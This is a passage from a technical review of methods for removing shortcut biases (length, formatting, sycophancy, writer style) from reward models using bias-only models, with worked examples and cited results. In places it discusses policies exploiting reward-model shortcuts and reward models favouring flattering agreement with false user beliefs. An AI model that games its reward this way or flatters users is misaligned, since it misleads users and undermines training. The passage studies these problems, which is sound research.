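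The policies trained with *ODIN* did better than those trained with a length penalty. Eight students compared the two methods' answers to 60 prompts at three levels of average length, matched between the methods. They preferred *ODIN*'s answers at each level, and the difference grew with length.

None of these methods uses the simplest bias-only model, a frozen formula of measured features in a product of experts. Clark and colleagues used something close to it for reading comprehension, with word overlap as the feature. For reward models, the evidence is indirect. Training with a frozen bias-only model amounts to subtraction, so the local regression is a fair guide to what such a formula would do. However, the regression is fitted to a reward model's scores rather than to the labels, so it also removes any exaggeration by the reward model of the labellers' preference for those features.

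### When extra length is worth having

Zhao and colleagues doubt that the correlation between length and reward should be zero, since some prompts explicitly ask for detail. A formula that uses only the answer must treat a long reply to "explain in detail" the same way as a long reply to "yes or no?".

One response is to reweight the reward based on the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Beyond excess and deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a component that analyses the prompt.

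A small extension of the worked example suggests that putting such a component inside the bias-only model would backfire, even though it would let the weight on length differ between kinds of prompt.

Take two equally common kinds of prompt, with the same spread of answer lengths. On how-to questions, quality rises by 1.2 for each unit of length, because longer answers leave out fewer steps. On requests for a one-line answer, quality falls by 0.6 per unit. As before, labellers add an unearned 0.5 per unit on both. A bias-only model with a single weight learns the average slope, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which leaves the main model with

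Dm = 1.0 × quality gap − 0.3 × length gap.

With this score, a typical longer answer still gains 0.9 per unit on how-to questions and loses 0.9 per unit on one-line requests. Both amounts are inaccurate but have the right sign.

If the bias-only model has a separate length weight for each kind of prompt, it learns 1.7 for how-to questions and −0.1 for one-line requests, and both fit the labels better than the single weight of 0.8 did. The main model is left with a length penalty of 1.2 on how-to questions and a length bonus of 0.6 on one-line requests. A typical longer answer now gains nothing on either kind of prompt. The bias-only model has learned the labellers' sensible judgement about when to be thorough and when to be brief, so the developer loses that judgement when discarding the bias-only model.

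The part of the system that the developer keeps should therefore be the part that uses the prompt. The prompt can help determine how much of the length effect to restore, or how strong the correction should be. The bias-only model should not use the prompt, even though it then predicts the labels less well. The overlap feature is a mild exception, since counting the shared words requires reading the prompt, but the count contains little information about what the prompt asked for.

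### Longer lists of features

A designer can catch shortcuts other than length by adding more features to the bias-only model. Huang and colleagues ran their local regression on the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of length, and accuracy across the 33 reward models rose by an average of 1.9 points. Evidently, formatting was either reducing accuracy itself or acting as a proxy for length, since heavily formatted answers tend to be long.

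In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues measured five features: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt. They searched trained reward models for individual neurons whose activity rose or fell with a feature across 500 examples, rather than fitting a score to the features. They then froze those neurons at their median values so that the feature could no longer affect the score through them. The edit changed under 2% of the neurons, most of them in the early layers. In the autumn leaves example, the edit put the correct answer ahead, at −3.06 against −3.13.

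The gentle edit did little harm elsewhere, but also little good. It avoided over-stripping largely because it removed so little. For FsfairX, accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was right went from 77.9% to 78.0%, and on pairs where the answer with fewer exclamation marks was right, from 71.1% to 72.2%. On pairs where the answer with fewer paragraphs was right, it fell from 75.6% to 74.9%. The test provides almost no evidence about bold text, because every model scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs where the plainer answer was right, which suggests there were only three such pairs. Using the edited FsfairX to label data for DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 39.5% but hardly shortened the average answer.

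The longest list belongs to *BiasReducer*, which has seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Several of these are matters of tone that no simple count captures. For each attribute, the method combines a rough text measurement with pairs of rewrites that deliberately raise or lower the attribute (hedging has only the measurement). From these it trains an encoder to track the attribute in the reward model's internal representation. It then edits the final layer, whose weights w turn that representation into a score:

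w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

Here C is the direction in which the representation moves when the attribute increases, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the covariance between the score and the encoder's reading of the attribute is zero, so this is decorrelation again, done after training. The method uses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. Those pairs contain the shortcuts too, so the more a shortcut helps to predict the labels, the less of it the method can remove within that limit.

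The longer list of features captured more of the bias. On pairs where voters had preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is still about chance, even though the pairs were chosen to test length and formatting, two of the most familiar shortcuts. Results on two other tests of superficial preferences improved by 8.3 and 6.9 points.

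In *BiasReducer*, the encoder's readings correlated with the attribute measurements at only 0.55 on average, even after training on measurements and rewrites, so having a word for an attribute such as "confidence" does not guarantee being able to measure it. The attributes that needed correcting also varied with the reward model and the test. On the voters' pairs, the single edit that looked best on the original training data gained 10.1 points, while choosing one edit afresh for each dataset gained 15.7. A frozen bias-only model lacks this flexibility because its designer settles the list of attributes and their weights once.

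A Qwen3-4B model trained on the edited scores wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward model, and a separate language model rated their quality slightly higher. For a small Llama model, rated quality stayed level while sycophancy fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Because both policies learned from the same edited reward model, these results are evidence of only one successful edit.

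### A shortcut that isn't on the lists

All of these lists start from habits that people have already noticed in chatbots. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) instead asked, in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, which properties of a preference pair predict that a reward model will memorise it.

The researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 of them and left out of five. If the models gave the right answer a 90% probability when they had trained on the pair and 40% when they hadn't, the pair's memorisation score is 50 points. A pair that the models get right either way scores near zero, because a general rule covers it. They then measured 84 features of every answer, including nine for length and complexity and others for politeness, emotion and refusal. They added what the datasets recorded about users and conversations,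 and fitted a model to see which of these predicted the scores.

One of their two datasets, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs of answers written by 21 language models. Aside from how strongly the user preferred one answer to the other, the best predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language model had written the answers. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, so they had to distinguish them by style and habits, and they came to strongly favour some over others. When an answer from a favoured model lost to one from a less favoured model, the reward models could memorise that pair, but they did badly on pairs of this kind that they hadn't trained on.

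Length and formatting counts would catch part of this, because some chatbots write longer answers or use more bold text than others. But the writer's identity helped to predict memorisation even when the analysis included 84 measured features, so it seems to capture something those features miss. Overlapping predictors are hard to separate, and Verhoeven and colleagues present their results as associations, not causes. Each of their estimates for unseen pairs also comes from only five models, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model found effects in the same direction.

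A designer could also add a feature for which language model wrote each answer. PRISM records this, though many preference datasets don't. The developer discards the bias-only model after training, so nobody needs to know the writer later. Each language model would get one weight, much like a chess rating. But the reward models broadly favoured the same language models as the users did, and presumably some of the 21 models do write better answers. Subtracting the weights would remove that difference in quality along with the difference in style. Length has the same problem, but less severely.

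The second dataset has a shortcut that this kind of formula can't express. All the answers to a given prompt come from the same model, so model identity can't distinguish them. Instead, memorisation was high for pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they raised. The recruitment round has the same value for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of Db. It could only matter in combination with some feature of the answers, such as length, if later recruits had different preferences about it, and the designer would have to guess which feature.

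The same experiments found that the reward models still relied on the length shortcut. They handled unseen pairs easily when the longer or more complex answer was preferred, but had to memorise many of the pairs where it wasn't. In PRISM, the preferred answers in the most heavily memorised pairs tended to be very short, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised to pairs where the preferred answer complied with the request, but had to memorise those where a refusal was better. Compliance isn't on any of the feature lists above either, and a designer would hesitate to add it, because complying with the user usually makes an answer good.

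### Five test pairs

Five invented preference pairs will help compare this kind of bias-only model with the others. In each pair, the labeller preferred the answer described first.

- **Padding.** The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One answer names Canberra and adds 80 tokens of history that nobody asked for. The other just names Canberra.
- **Bold text.** The prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors. Both answers give the same advice in the same words, but one has four phrases in bold.
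- **Missing step.** The prompt asks how to install a router. One answer gives every step. The other leaves one out and is 40 tokens shorter.
- **One sentence.** The prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. One answer obeys. The other runs 150 tokens longer and has two bold phrases.
- **Agreement.** The user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer supplies a reason. The other explains that it isn't visible. They have the same length and no formatting.

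The labeller followed a shortcut in three of the pairs (padding, bold text and agreement) and a quality signal in the other two. Suppose the bias-only model has learned to add 0.5 to a response's score for every 100 tokens and 0.25 for every bold phrase.

| Pair | Db | Bias-only probability for the preferred answer | Effect on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.4 | 60% | Loses most or all of the shortcut |
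| Bold text | 1.0 | 73% | Loses the shortcut, perhaps with a penalty left over |
| Missing step | 0.2 | 55% | Keeps most of the quality signal |
| One sentence | −1.25 | 22% | Learns the quality signal, with too large a gap |
| Agreement | 0 | 50% | Learns the shortcut in full |

If 60% of labellers would choose the longer answer in the padding pair, the main model scores the two answers equally, because the subtraction removes the entire log-odds of 0.4. In the bold text pair, the average weight is too large if only 60% of labellers would choose the bold version. The main model's score difference is then 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, which penalizes the bold answer for its formatting. A policy trained on that score might avoid bold text even for a warning that needs it.

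If 88% of labellers prefer the complete instructions, as in the earlier example, the main model keeps 1.8 of the full log-odds of 2. The formula removes only 0.2 for the missing step, because it depends on the number of missing tokens (40) and not on their content. The loss grows with the length of the missing material. If an answer left out 400 tokens of necessary steps, the main model would lose the full 2.

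On the one-sentence pair, the bias-only model is confidently wrong, so the pair has a strong effect on the main model's training. If 80% of labellers prefer the short summary, a log-odds of 1.4, the main model has to reach 2.6 to offset the error. That ranks the summaries correctly, and the exaggerated preference does no harm if the main model has learned to follow the instruction. But the main model could lower the loss on this pair just as well by learning that short answers are better, and nothing in the formula favours learning to follow the instruction instead.

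For the agreement pair, every measurement is the same for both answers, so training proceeds as if there were no bias-only model, and the main model learns to tell people that they can see the wall from the Moon. Adding the overlap feature would hardly help, because an answer that corrects the user repeats the words "Great Wall" and "Moon" about as often as one that agrees.

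## Small or briefly trained networks as bias-only models

A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts the preference data contain can use a second neural network as the bias-only model instead of a formula. The network takes the whole prompt and answer as input, so in principle it could learn to detect agreement with the user as easily as length. The developer keeps the network small or trains it only briefly, hoping it will learn little beyond the shortcuts.

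A developer can weaken a network by limiting its size, its training data or its training time, and each method has different side effects. A small network can represent only fairly simple rules, but it usually trains on the full dataset and can memorise some of the pairs it will later score. A full-sized network trained on a few thousand pairs could represent complicated rules but has too few examples to learn them, and nearly all the pairs it scores are new to it. A network stopped after a few training steps has learned whatever lowered the loss fastest, and its predictions usually have low confidence.

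All of these methods rest on the premise that a limited learner picks up shortcuts first. Clark and colleagues defended this premise in 2020 by noting that many known dataset biases are simple patterns. They conceded that some biases may be complex, but expected those to do less harm because models are less prone to learn them. The method also requires that the limited learner not pick up quality signals. If it does, the subtraction removes those signals from the main model along with the shortcuts.

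### What a four-million-parameter network learns

The main evidence for the premise comes from Sanh and colleagues' work on language inference. Their main model was BERT-base, a pretrained network with 110 million parameters, and their bias-only model was TinyBERT, a pretrained network with two layers and 4 million parameters. They trained both on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 premise–hypothesis pairs. TinyBERT labelled 67% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with 84% for BERT-base.

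To find out what the small network had learned, the researchers hand-sorted 1,000 training examples that it had labelled wrongly with high confidence. In 43% of them, the network had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation such as "not" or "never". In another 43%, it had answered that the hypothesis follows, and the two sentences shared at least five words. Together, these two previously described shortcuts matched 86% of these errors. The researchers also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" often led to "contradiction", a pattern they hadn't been looking for.

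These errors explain why the network fails but give little evidence about why it succeeds. A classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on MNLI hypotheses alone reached 54%, 13 points below TinyBERT. That difference probably comes partly from word overlap and partly from real inference, and a sample of errors can't show how much comes from each.

Sanh and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting a digit in front of the hypothesis in 20,000 training examples. In a chosen share of these, the digit indicated the correct label. The small network came to rely on the digit. Once at least 60% of the digits were correct, an ordinary BERT-base lost accuracy faster than one trained in a product of experts with the small network. As the share approached 100%, the product of experts failed too, because there were almost no examples left where the digit was wrong. The main model needs such examples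 to learn not to rely on a shortcut, so the method can't remove one that always agrees with the labels.

### Ordinary and adversarial results

The most informative test is HANS, a set of 30,000 inference examples in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the examples. It doesn't follow, for instance, when the premise is "The cat caught the mouse" and the hypothesis is "The mouse caught the cat." The table gives accuracy for each half, and the HANS average is calculated from those two figures.

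| Model | Ordinary test | HANS, follows | HANS, doesn't follow | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Small network alone (4 million) | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% |
| BERT-base with the 4-million network | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| BERT-base with a 41-million network | 28% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

With the 4-million-parameter network as the bias-only model, the main model gained 30 points on the half of HANS where the word-overlap shortcut fails and lost 17 on the half where it works. Its average on HANS rose by only about six points, and its score on the ordinary test fell by three. Clark and colleagues' 2019 method, which uses a bias-only model designed for word overlap, averaged 67.9% on HANS. The small network did about as well without anyone having to identify the shortcut first.

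The product of experts did less well on other tests. On MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, it scored 76.5%, against 77.0% for ordinary training. On the fact-checking test balanced against shortcuts, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reached 66.3% with a bias-only model that read only the claim.

The clearest sign of over-stripping comes from reading comprehension. Training with the small network lowered the score on ordinary passages from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised the score on passages with planted sentences only from 54.0 to 54.9. When the researchers added the ordinary loss back, both scores rose, to 86.5 and 56.8. On HANS, the same change had raised ordinary accuracy but lost some of the improvement on the harder half. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small network had learned more useful information in reading comprehension,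 so removing everything it had learned was a mistake.

### How weak is weak enough

For the last row of the table, Sanh and colleagues repeated the inference training with bias-only models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the bias-only model grew, the main model's accuracy on the harder half of HANS increased up to a point, while its accuracy on ordinary data fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest bias-only model, the main model reached 97% on the harder half and 28% on ordinary data, which is worse than random guessing among three labels.

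The main model scored 97% on the half where the shortcut fails and 3% on the other half, which means it answered "doesn't follow" about 97% of the time on both. It had learned the word-overlap shortcut in reverse, so the 97% doesn't reflect any understanding of the sentences. A developer who checked only the examples where the shortcut fails would have picked this model as the best of the series.

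Sanh and colleagues explain the collapse by how a stronger bias-only model changes the main model's gradient. The stronger model predicts more examples correctly with high confidence, and those examples then contribute almost nothing to training, so the main model learns increasingly from a shrinking set of exceptions. The 41-million-parameter network had less than 40% of the main model's parameters, so making the bias-only model clearly smaller than the main model isn't enough to prevent the collapse.

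Clark and colleagues found the same limit when they built bias-only models from part of the main network. On animal photographs, a small branch attached after the first block of layers improved accuracy on misleading backgrounds. A branch after the second block helped slightly less, and one after the third lowered accuracy. For language inference, they tried the third and sixth of BERT's twelve layers, but neither helped, possibly because even the lower layers represent a lot about language. They used a modified bag-of-words network instead.

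Their joint training method, called a mixed-capacity ensemble, raised accuracy from 75.6% to 77.6% on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and lowered accuracy on ordinary data by one point. Using a bias-only model that reads only the hypothesis raised accuracy on the same examples to 79.8%, but lowered it on ordinary data by seven points. On HANS, the mixed-capacity ensemble gained three points and the hypothesis-only model about one. The general-purpose network removed less of the shortcut that the specialised model targeted, but it also reduced a second shortcut and discarded less of the useful information.

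### A full-sized network with 2,000 examples

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, restricted the data instead of the network. They first checked that a full-sized network learns shortcuts early. They appended a digit to 30% of MNLI hypotheses, made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those cases, and trained BERT-base on the whole dataset. Within 10,000 training steps, the model scored about 100% on a test where the digit always matched the label and close to zero on one where it never did.

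An early checkpoint still made a poor bias-only model because its predictions were too uncertain. After one pass over 5,000 examples, the network usually gave its chosen label a probability of around 0.4, when an even split among the three labels would give 0.33. A preference model this unsure might give the likelier answer a probability of 55%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and subtracting that would barely change the main model. Utama and colleagues therefore trained a copy of BERT-base for three passes over 2,000 examples, so that it overfitted to the patterns it had found and became confident. For the easier task of spotting duplicate questions, they used 500 examples and four passes.

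Utama and colleagues chose these settings without looking at any adversarial test. The bias-only model had to label 60% to 70% of unseen training examples correctly, with a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions, which made it badly overconfident. They wanted this overconfidence because it separates the examples that fit the shortcuts more sharply from the rest. But Xiong and colleagues later found that too much miscalibration harms the main model, which counts against this approach, particularly for preference data.

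Using this bias-only model in a product of experts raised the main model's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, while one designed around word overlap raised it to 67.9%. Accuracy on ordinary data fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, about two points more than with the designed model. On duplicate questions, the score for recognising non-duplicates with similar wording rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but the score for real duplicates in the ordinary test fell from 87.9 to 77.4.

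To reduce these losses, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the bias-only model's influence during training. For a preference pair, this would mean multiplying Db by a number that falls from 1 to 0.8. In the inference experiment, this recovered 1.2 points on ordinary data but lost 1.7 on HANS. On the duplicate-question task, they used a related method that reweights examples and let the multiplier fall to zero. The main model returned to its original reliance on word overlap, so it could evidently still learn the shortcut near the end of training.

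The best argument for leaving the shortcut unnamed is how these models transferred to four other inference datasets. For this test, Utama and colleagues replaced the product of experts with a training rule that limits confidence on easy examples. The model debiased with the network trained on 2,000 examples did better than the baseline on all four datasets, by 1.1 points on average, while the model debiased only for word overlap did better on two and worse on the other two.

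They also trained ten such bias-only models from different random starts and samples. One failed to learn anything. The others labelled 79% to 85% of examples correctly where word overlap gives the right answer, and 56% to 59% where it doesn't. On a similar split for hypothesis-only cues, the figures were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. So the networks reliably depended on both shortcuts, but they were also well above chance on the examples where each shortcut fails. The other shortcut may explain part of that accuracy, but it is hard to believe that a pretrained network with 110 million parameters learned only shortcuts from 2,000 labelled examples.

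### When both models are right for different reasons

A product of experts reduces the weight of an example whenever the bias-only model predicts it correctly, which makes sense if the main model would have used the same shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested that assumption on MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with bias-only models that were either small or limited to part of the input. In around a third to a half of examples, the bias-only model didn't predict how the main model would behave, and the two models' predictions depended on noticeably different parts of the text. They conclude that reducing the weight of these examples wastes training data.

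Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned this finding into a remedy. For each example they estimate how much every word contributed to each model's output, by multiplying the word's internal representation by the gradient of the output with respect to it and taking the size of the result. The cosine similarity between the two models' lists of contributions is a number ρ between 0 and 1. It determines the mix of losses:

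loss = ρ* · (product-of-experts loss) + α · (1 − ρ*) · (ordinary loss), with ρ* = ρ^(p^β).

Here p is the combined model's probability for the correct label, and α and β are settings. When the combined model is confidently right, p is near 1 and ρ* is close to ρ. The example then counts as biased and gets less weight if the two models used the same words, but the main model trains on it normally if they used different words. When the combined model is confidently wrong, p is near 0 and ρ* is close to 1, so the product of experts applies in full.

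With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, the remedy left accuracy on HANS almost unchanged from the plain product of experts (68.1% against 68.0%) but raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 81.1% to 82.8%, recovering about half of the 3.6 points lost to debiasing. On fact checking, where the bias-only model was a full-sized network that read only the claim, the remedy scored 67.0% on the balanced test, against 65.2% for a fixed mix of the two losses. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so the second gain is uncertain. Modarressi and colleagues describe this variability as the main limitation, because every choice of α and β needs several training runs.

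The remedy would probably work better for some shortcuts in reward models than for others. It should help when the two models score an answer for visibly different reasons, such as when one rewards an emoji and the other a correct figure. Length is harder to handle because no particular word carries it. If an answer includes an extra installation step, a small network that rewards extra words and a large one that rewards the step itself might both assign most of the credit to the same sentence. Their attributions would then be very similar, and training would treat the quality signal as a shortcut.

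### Small reward models are good judges

All of these experiments use tasks on which a tiny network does clearly worse than a large one, but recent small reward models perform much closer to large ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated preference pairs. The smallest, from the Qwen3 family, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks. An earlier reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 71.2%, and the best earlier open one, with 70 billion, scored 73.8%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 79.3%.

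One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, shows how much of this is due to style. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies their style. In the easy condition the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that judged only by style would score about 100%, 50% and 0% in these conditions, respectively.

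| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style alone (hypothetical) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The small model depends more on style than the large one. As the premise predicts, it nearly matches the large model in the easy condition and is 15 points behind in the hard one. But with style held equal, it still identifies the correct answer 78% of the time, which stylistic shortcuts can't explain. Using it as the bias-only model would remove much of that ability from the main model.

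Scores on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, indicate that a 0.6-billion-parameter network would strip out much of the main model's judgement of refusals, relevance and mathematics, and leave more of its factual knowledge. In most of the benchmark's categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. On safety, the 0.6-billion model scored 84.4% and the 8-billion one 94.0%. Their scores were 79.4% and 96.4% on staying focused on the question, 71.6% and 77.0% in mathematics, and 58.2% and 79.8% on factual accuracy, the widest gap of the four.

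Even smaller networks can judge well. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety. Together they scored 86.4% on RewardBench at 400 million parameters each and 78.4% at 150 million. Comparisons with other reward models aren't quite fair, since Pan's models see both answers at once. The best reasoning models used DoRA, which trains a small adjustment to the weights instead of all of them. Limiting what training can change may therefore not weaken a pretrained network, since the network keeps everything it learned in pretraining.

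Curated data partly explain these results. In Pan's comparison, an older reward model with 400 million parameters scored 64.9% on RewardBench. A small network trained on raw pairs full of shortcuts would presumably judge less well than the Skywork models. But a briefly trained model isn't necessarily weak either. In a preliminary run, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model surpassed the earlier 70-billion-parameter model after training on 1.8% of their data, or about 290,000 pairs. That is still far more than 2,000 pairs, and there is little evidence about reward models trained on so few.

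Accuracy on the training labels can't show whether a network is weak enough. Utama and colleagues' target of 60% to 70% made sense for MNLI, where a fully trained model reaches 84%. On preference data, human disagreement narrows the gap between shallow and fully trained models. Choosing the longer answer was right for up to 63% of the pairs in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, while ordinary reward models were right on about 62% of human comparisons in their experiments and 70% in Zhao and colleagues'. A developer who applied the same target to preference data could accept a fully trained reward model as "shallow". Accuracy on pairs matched for length and formatting would be a better guide, because a network that scores well above 50% on matched pairs has learned something besides these two shortcuts.

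### Easy quality signals and hard shortcuts

Some quality signals, such as fluency and relevance, are simple enough for almost any pretrained network to learn. If most pairs contain two fluent, relevant answers, the bias-only model learns little about either signal from the labels, so the main model loses little of them. If the data has many garbled or off-topic answers, the bias-only model could learn both signals well, which would make the main model less likely to penalise a policy that starts to ramble.

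Clark and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in questions about images. A model can infer from the words "how many" that the answer should be a number, which is useful even though the pattern is simple. They therefore kept the small network after training, but only to rule out answers to which it gives a very low probability. The main model chooses among the rest. On ordinary data, the threshold discards the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time. Filtering answers this way raised accuracy on the test with changed answer patterns from 66.1% to 68.4%. A developer of reward models could similarly keep the small network to reject gibberish and irrelevant answers, though the threshold would need testing because a policy might learn to exploit it.

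Formatting is a shortcut that fits the premise well. *SteerRM* (2026), which edits individual features inside trained reward models, found format-related features concentrated in the shallow layers, so a bias-only model built from those layers is attractive. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) trained such a model for language tasks, using the main model's own shallow representations and training both models together. Their method did significantly better than other debiasing methods on two of three tasks.

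A small network also seems able to learn a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly reward rises or falls as an answer becomes more typical of a given language model. The average strength of the correlation was 0.12 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.09 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version. Both correlations are weak, but the smaller model does pick up the pattern. This is an advantage over a formula, which can capture a writer's habits only if someone has listed them.

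Flattery should be harder to learn, because a network has to infer what the user believes before it can reward agreement. The difficulty depends on how openly the user states the belief. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggested answer to questions that each reward model otherwise got right. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model then preferred the wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version. The small model showed more of the shortcut in this form, perhaps because matching an answer to words in the prompt takes no deep understanding.

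Studies of language models that write answers disagree about whether larger models agree with the user more often. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeat the user's preferred answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models give way to incorrect opinions less often. It would be unwise to assume that a small network always has more or always has less of this shortcut.

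Even a bias-only model that captures agreement can't separate flattery from confirmation of a correct answer. When the user suggested the correct answer, the 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed 84% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 96%. Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preference for agreement by deleting a single direction from the models' internal representation, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Subtracting a small network that rewards agreement would have the same problem.

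A reward model starts with the leanings of the language model it was built from, so stopping training early also brings in biases that aren't shortcuts in the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that models built on Llama lean towards words about agency and those built on Gemma towards words about communion. This 2026 study compared checkpoints after 1,000 and 9,578 steps, on the expectation that these leanings would fade with training. If an early checkpoint serves as the bias-only model, it adds its leaning to the combined score, and the main model has to learn an opposite leaning to cancel it wherever the labels don't support it.

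### What researchers have used instead

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a small or early-stopped reward model as the bias-only model in a product of experts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the method to language inference and notes that training with a separate bias model requires more computation. For reward models, the nearest precedent is still Shen and colleagues' 2023 method, but its bias-only model is small and also reads noisy input, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

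*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a related idea. It creates additional training pairs, scores them with a baseline reward model, and keeps only those where the baseline's probability differs from the correct label by more than 0.2. Training then concentrates on pairs where the baseline is uncertain or wrong, much as it does in a product of experts. But the baseline is an ordinary reward model, and its score never enters the final model's loss, so training doesn't push the final model to cancel that score.

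Other methods don't use a bias-only model. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to recover the hidden variables behind real preferences directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrite answers in ways that preserve their meaning, measure how far the current reward model's preference shifts, and give less weight to the pairs where it shifts most. This tests whether a feature should matter, which can't be determined from whether a small network succeeds or fails.

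Some researchers instead use the weak model as a teacher, which makes sense only if it has learned a good deal about quality. In the experiments of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a weak reward model trained on human labels supplies the labels for a stronger one. The same network can learn both shortcuts and quality, and a developer who subtracts it then discards some of what it learned about quality.

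### The five test pairs

This kind of bias-only model handles the five test pairs differently depending on its strength. The table compares two invented networks, a tiny one that has learned mostly surface patterns and a capable one that judges roughly as a modern reward model with a few hundred million parameters might. As before, 60% of labellers prefer the padded answer, 60% the bold one, 88% the complete instructions and 80% the one-sentence summary. The share who prefer the answer that agrees about the Great Wall is assumed to be 69%. The main model's gap is the full log-odds minus Db.

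| Pair | Full log-odds | Db, tiny | Main model's gap | Db, capable | Main model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bold text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Missing step | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One sentence | 1.4 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Agreement | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Both networks remove the preferences for padding and bold text. This example assumes the gaps are exact, which is optimistic. An overfitted network might give the bold answer a lead of 1.5, and the main model would then penalise bold text by 1.1.

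In the missing-step example, the tiny network behaves like the formula because it detects little beyond the 40 extra tokens in the longer answer. The capable network detects that the shorter instructions are incomplete, so using it as the bias-only model reduces the main model's reward gap between the two answers from 2.0 to 0.5. The main model still ranks them correctly, but a policy has much less incentive to include every step.

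The tiny network gets the one-sentence pair wrong because it scores the longer, bolder summary higher. The main model has to compensate, as it did with the formula. The capable network has partly learned to check the instruction. Its lead of 0.5 is modest because instructions like this are difficult even for good small reward models. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the right answer in only 40% of RewardBench 2's tests of precise instructions.

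A network can improve on the formula only for the agreement pair. The tiny network might have learned that answers containing "isn't" or "actually" tend to lose, which removes some of the shortcut. The capable network detects that an answer accepts the user's premise, which removes nearly all of the shortcut. But it would also give a lead of about 0.7 to an answer that accepts a true premise, such as an answer to why the Moon has phases. If 88% of labellers prefer that answer to one that wrongly disputes the question, the full lead is 2.0, but the main model learns only 1.3 of it.

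## Bias-only models fed noisy inputs

A small bias-only model still receives the full answers, and even a small pretrained network can learn a lot from them. A developer can also corrupt the network's input so that each answer keeps its length but loses most of its meaning. Shen and colleagues did this with random noise.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token, and its later layers work only from these lists. Shen and colleagues change the bias-only model's input from X to

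X′ = X + N,

where X holds the embeddings of the prompt and answer, and N holds random numbers from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The main model reads X without noise.

The noise changes the embeddings but not their number, so a 180-token answer still reaches the network as 180 embeddings. It also preserves their order, at least in BLOOMZ, the model family Shen and colleagues used for the bias-only model, because BLOOMZ encodes position in its attention layers rather than in the embeddings. With enough noise, the bias-only model should be able to learn little besides length.

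The noise also obscures the prompt, which helps because a bias-only model that can't tell how-to questions from one-line requests can't learn when labellers think an answer should be thorough.

### What survives at each noise level

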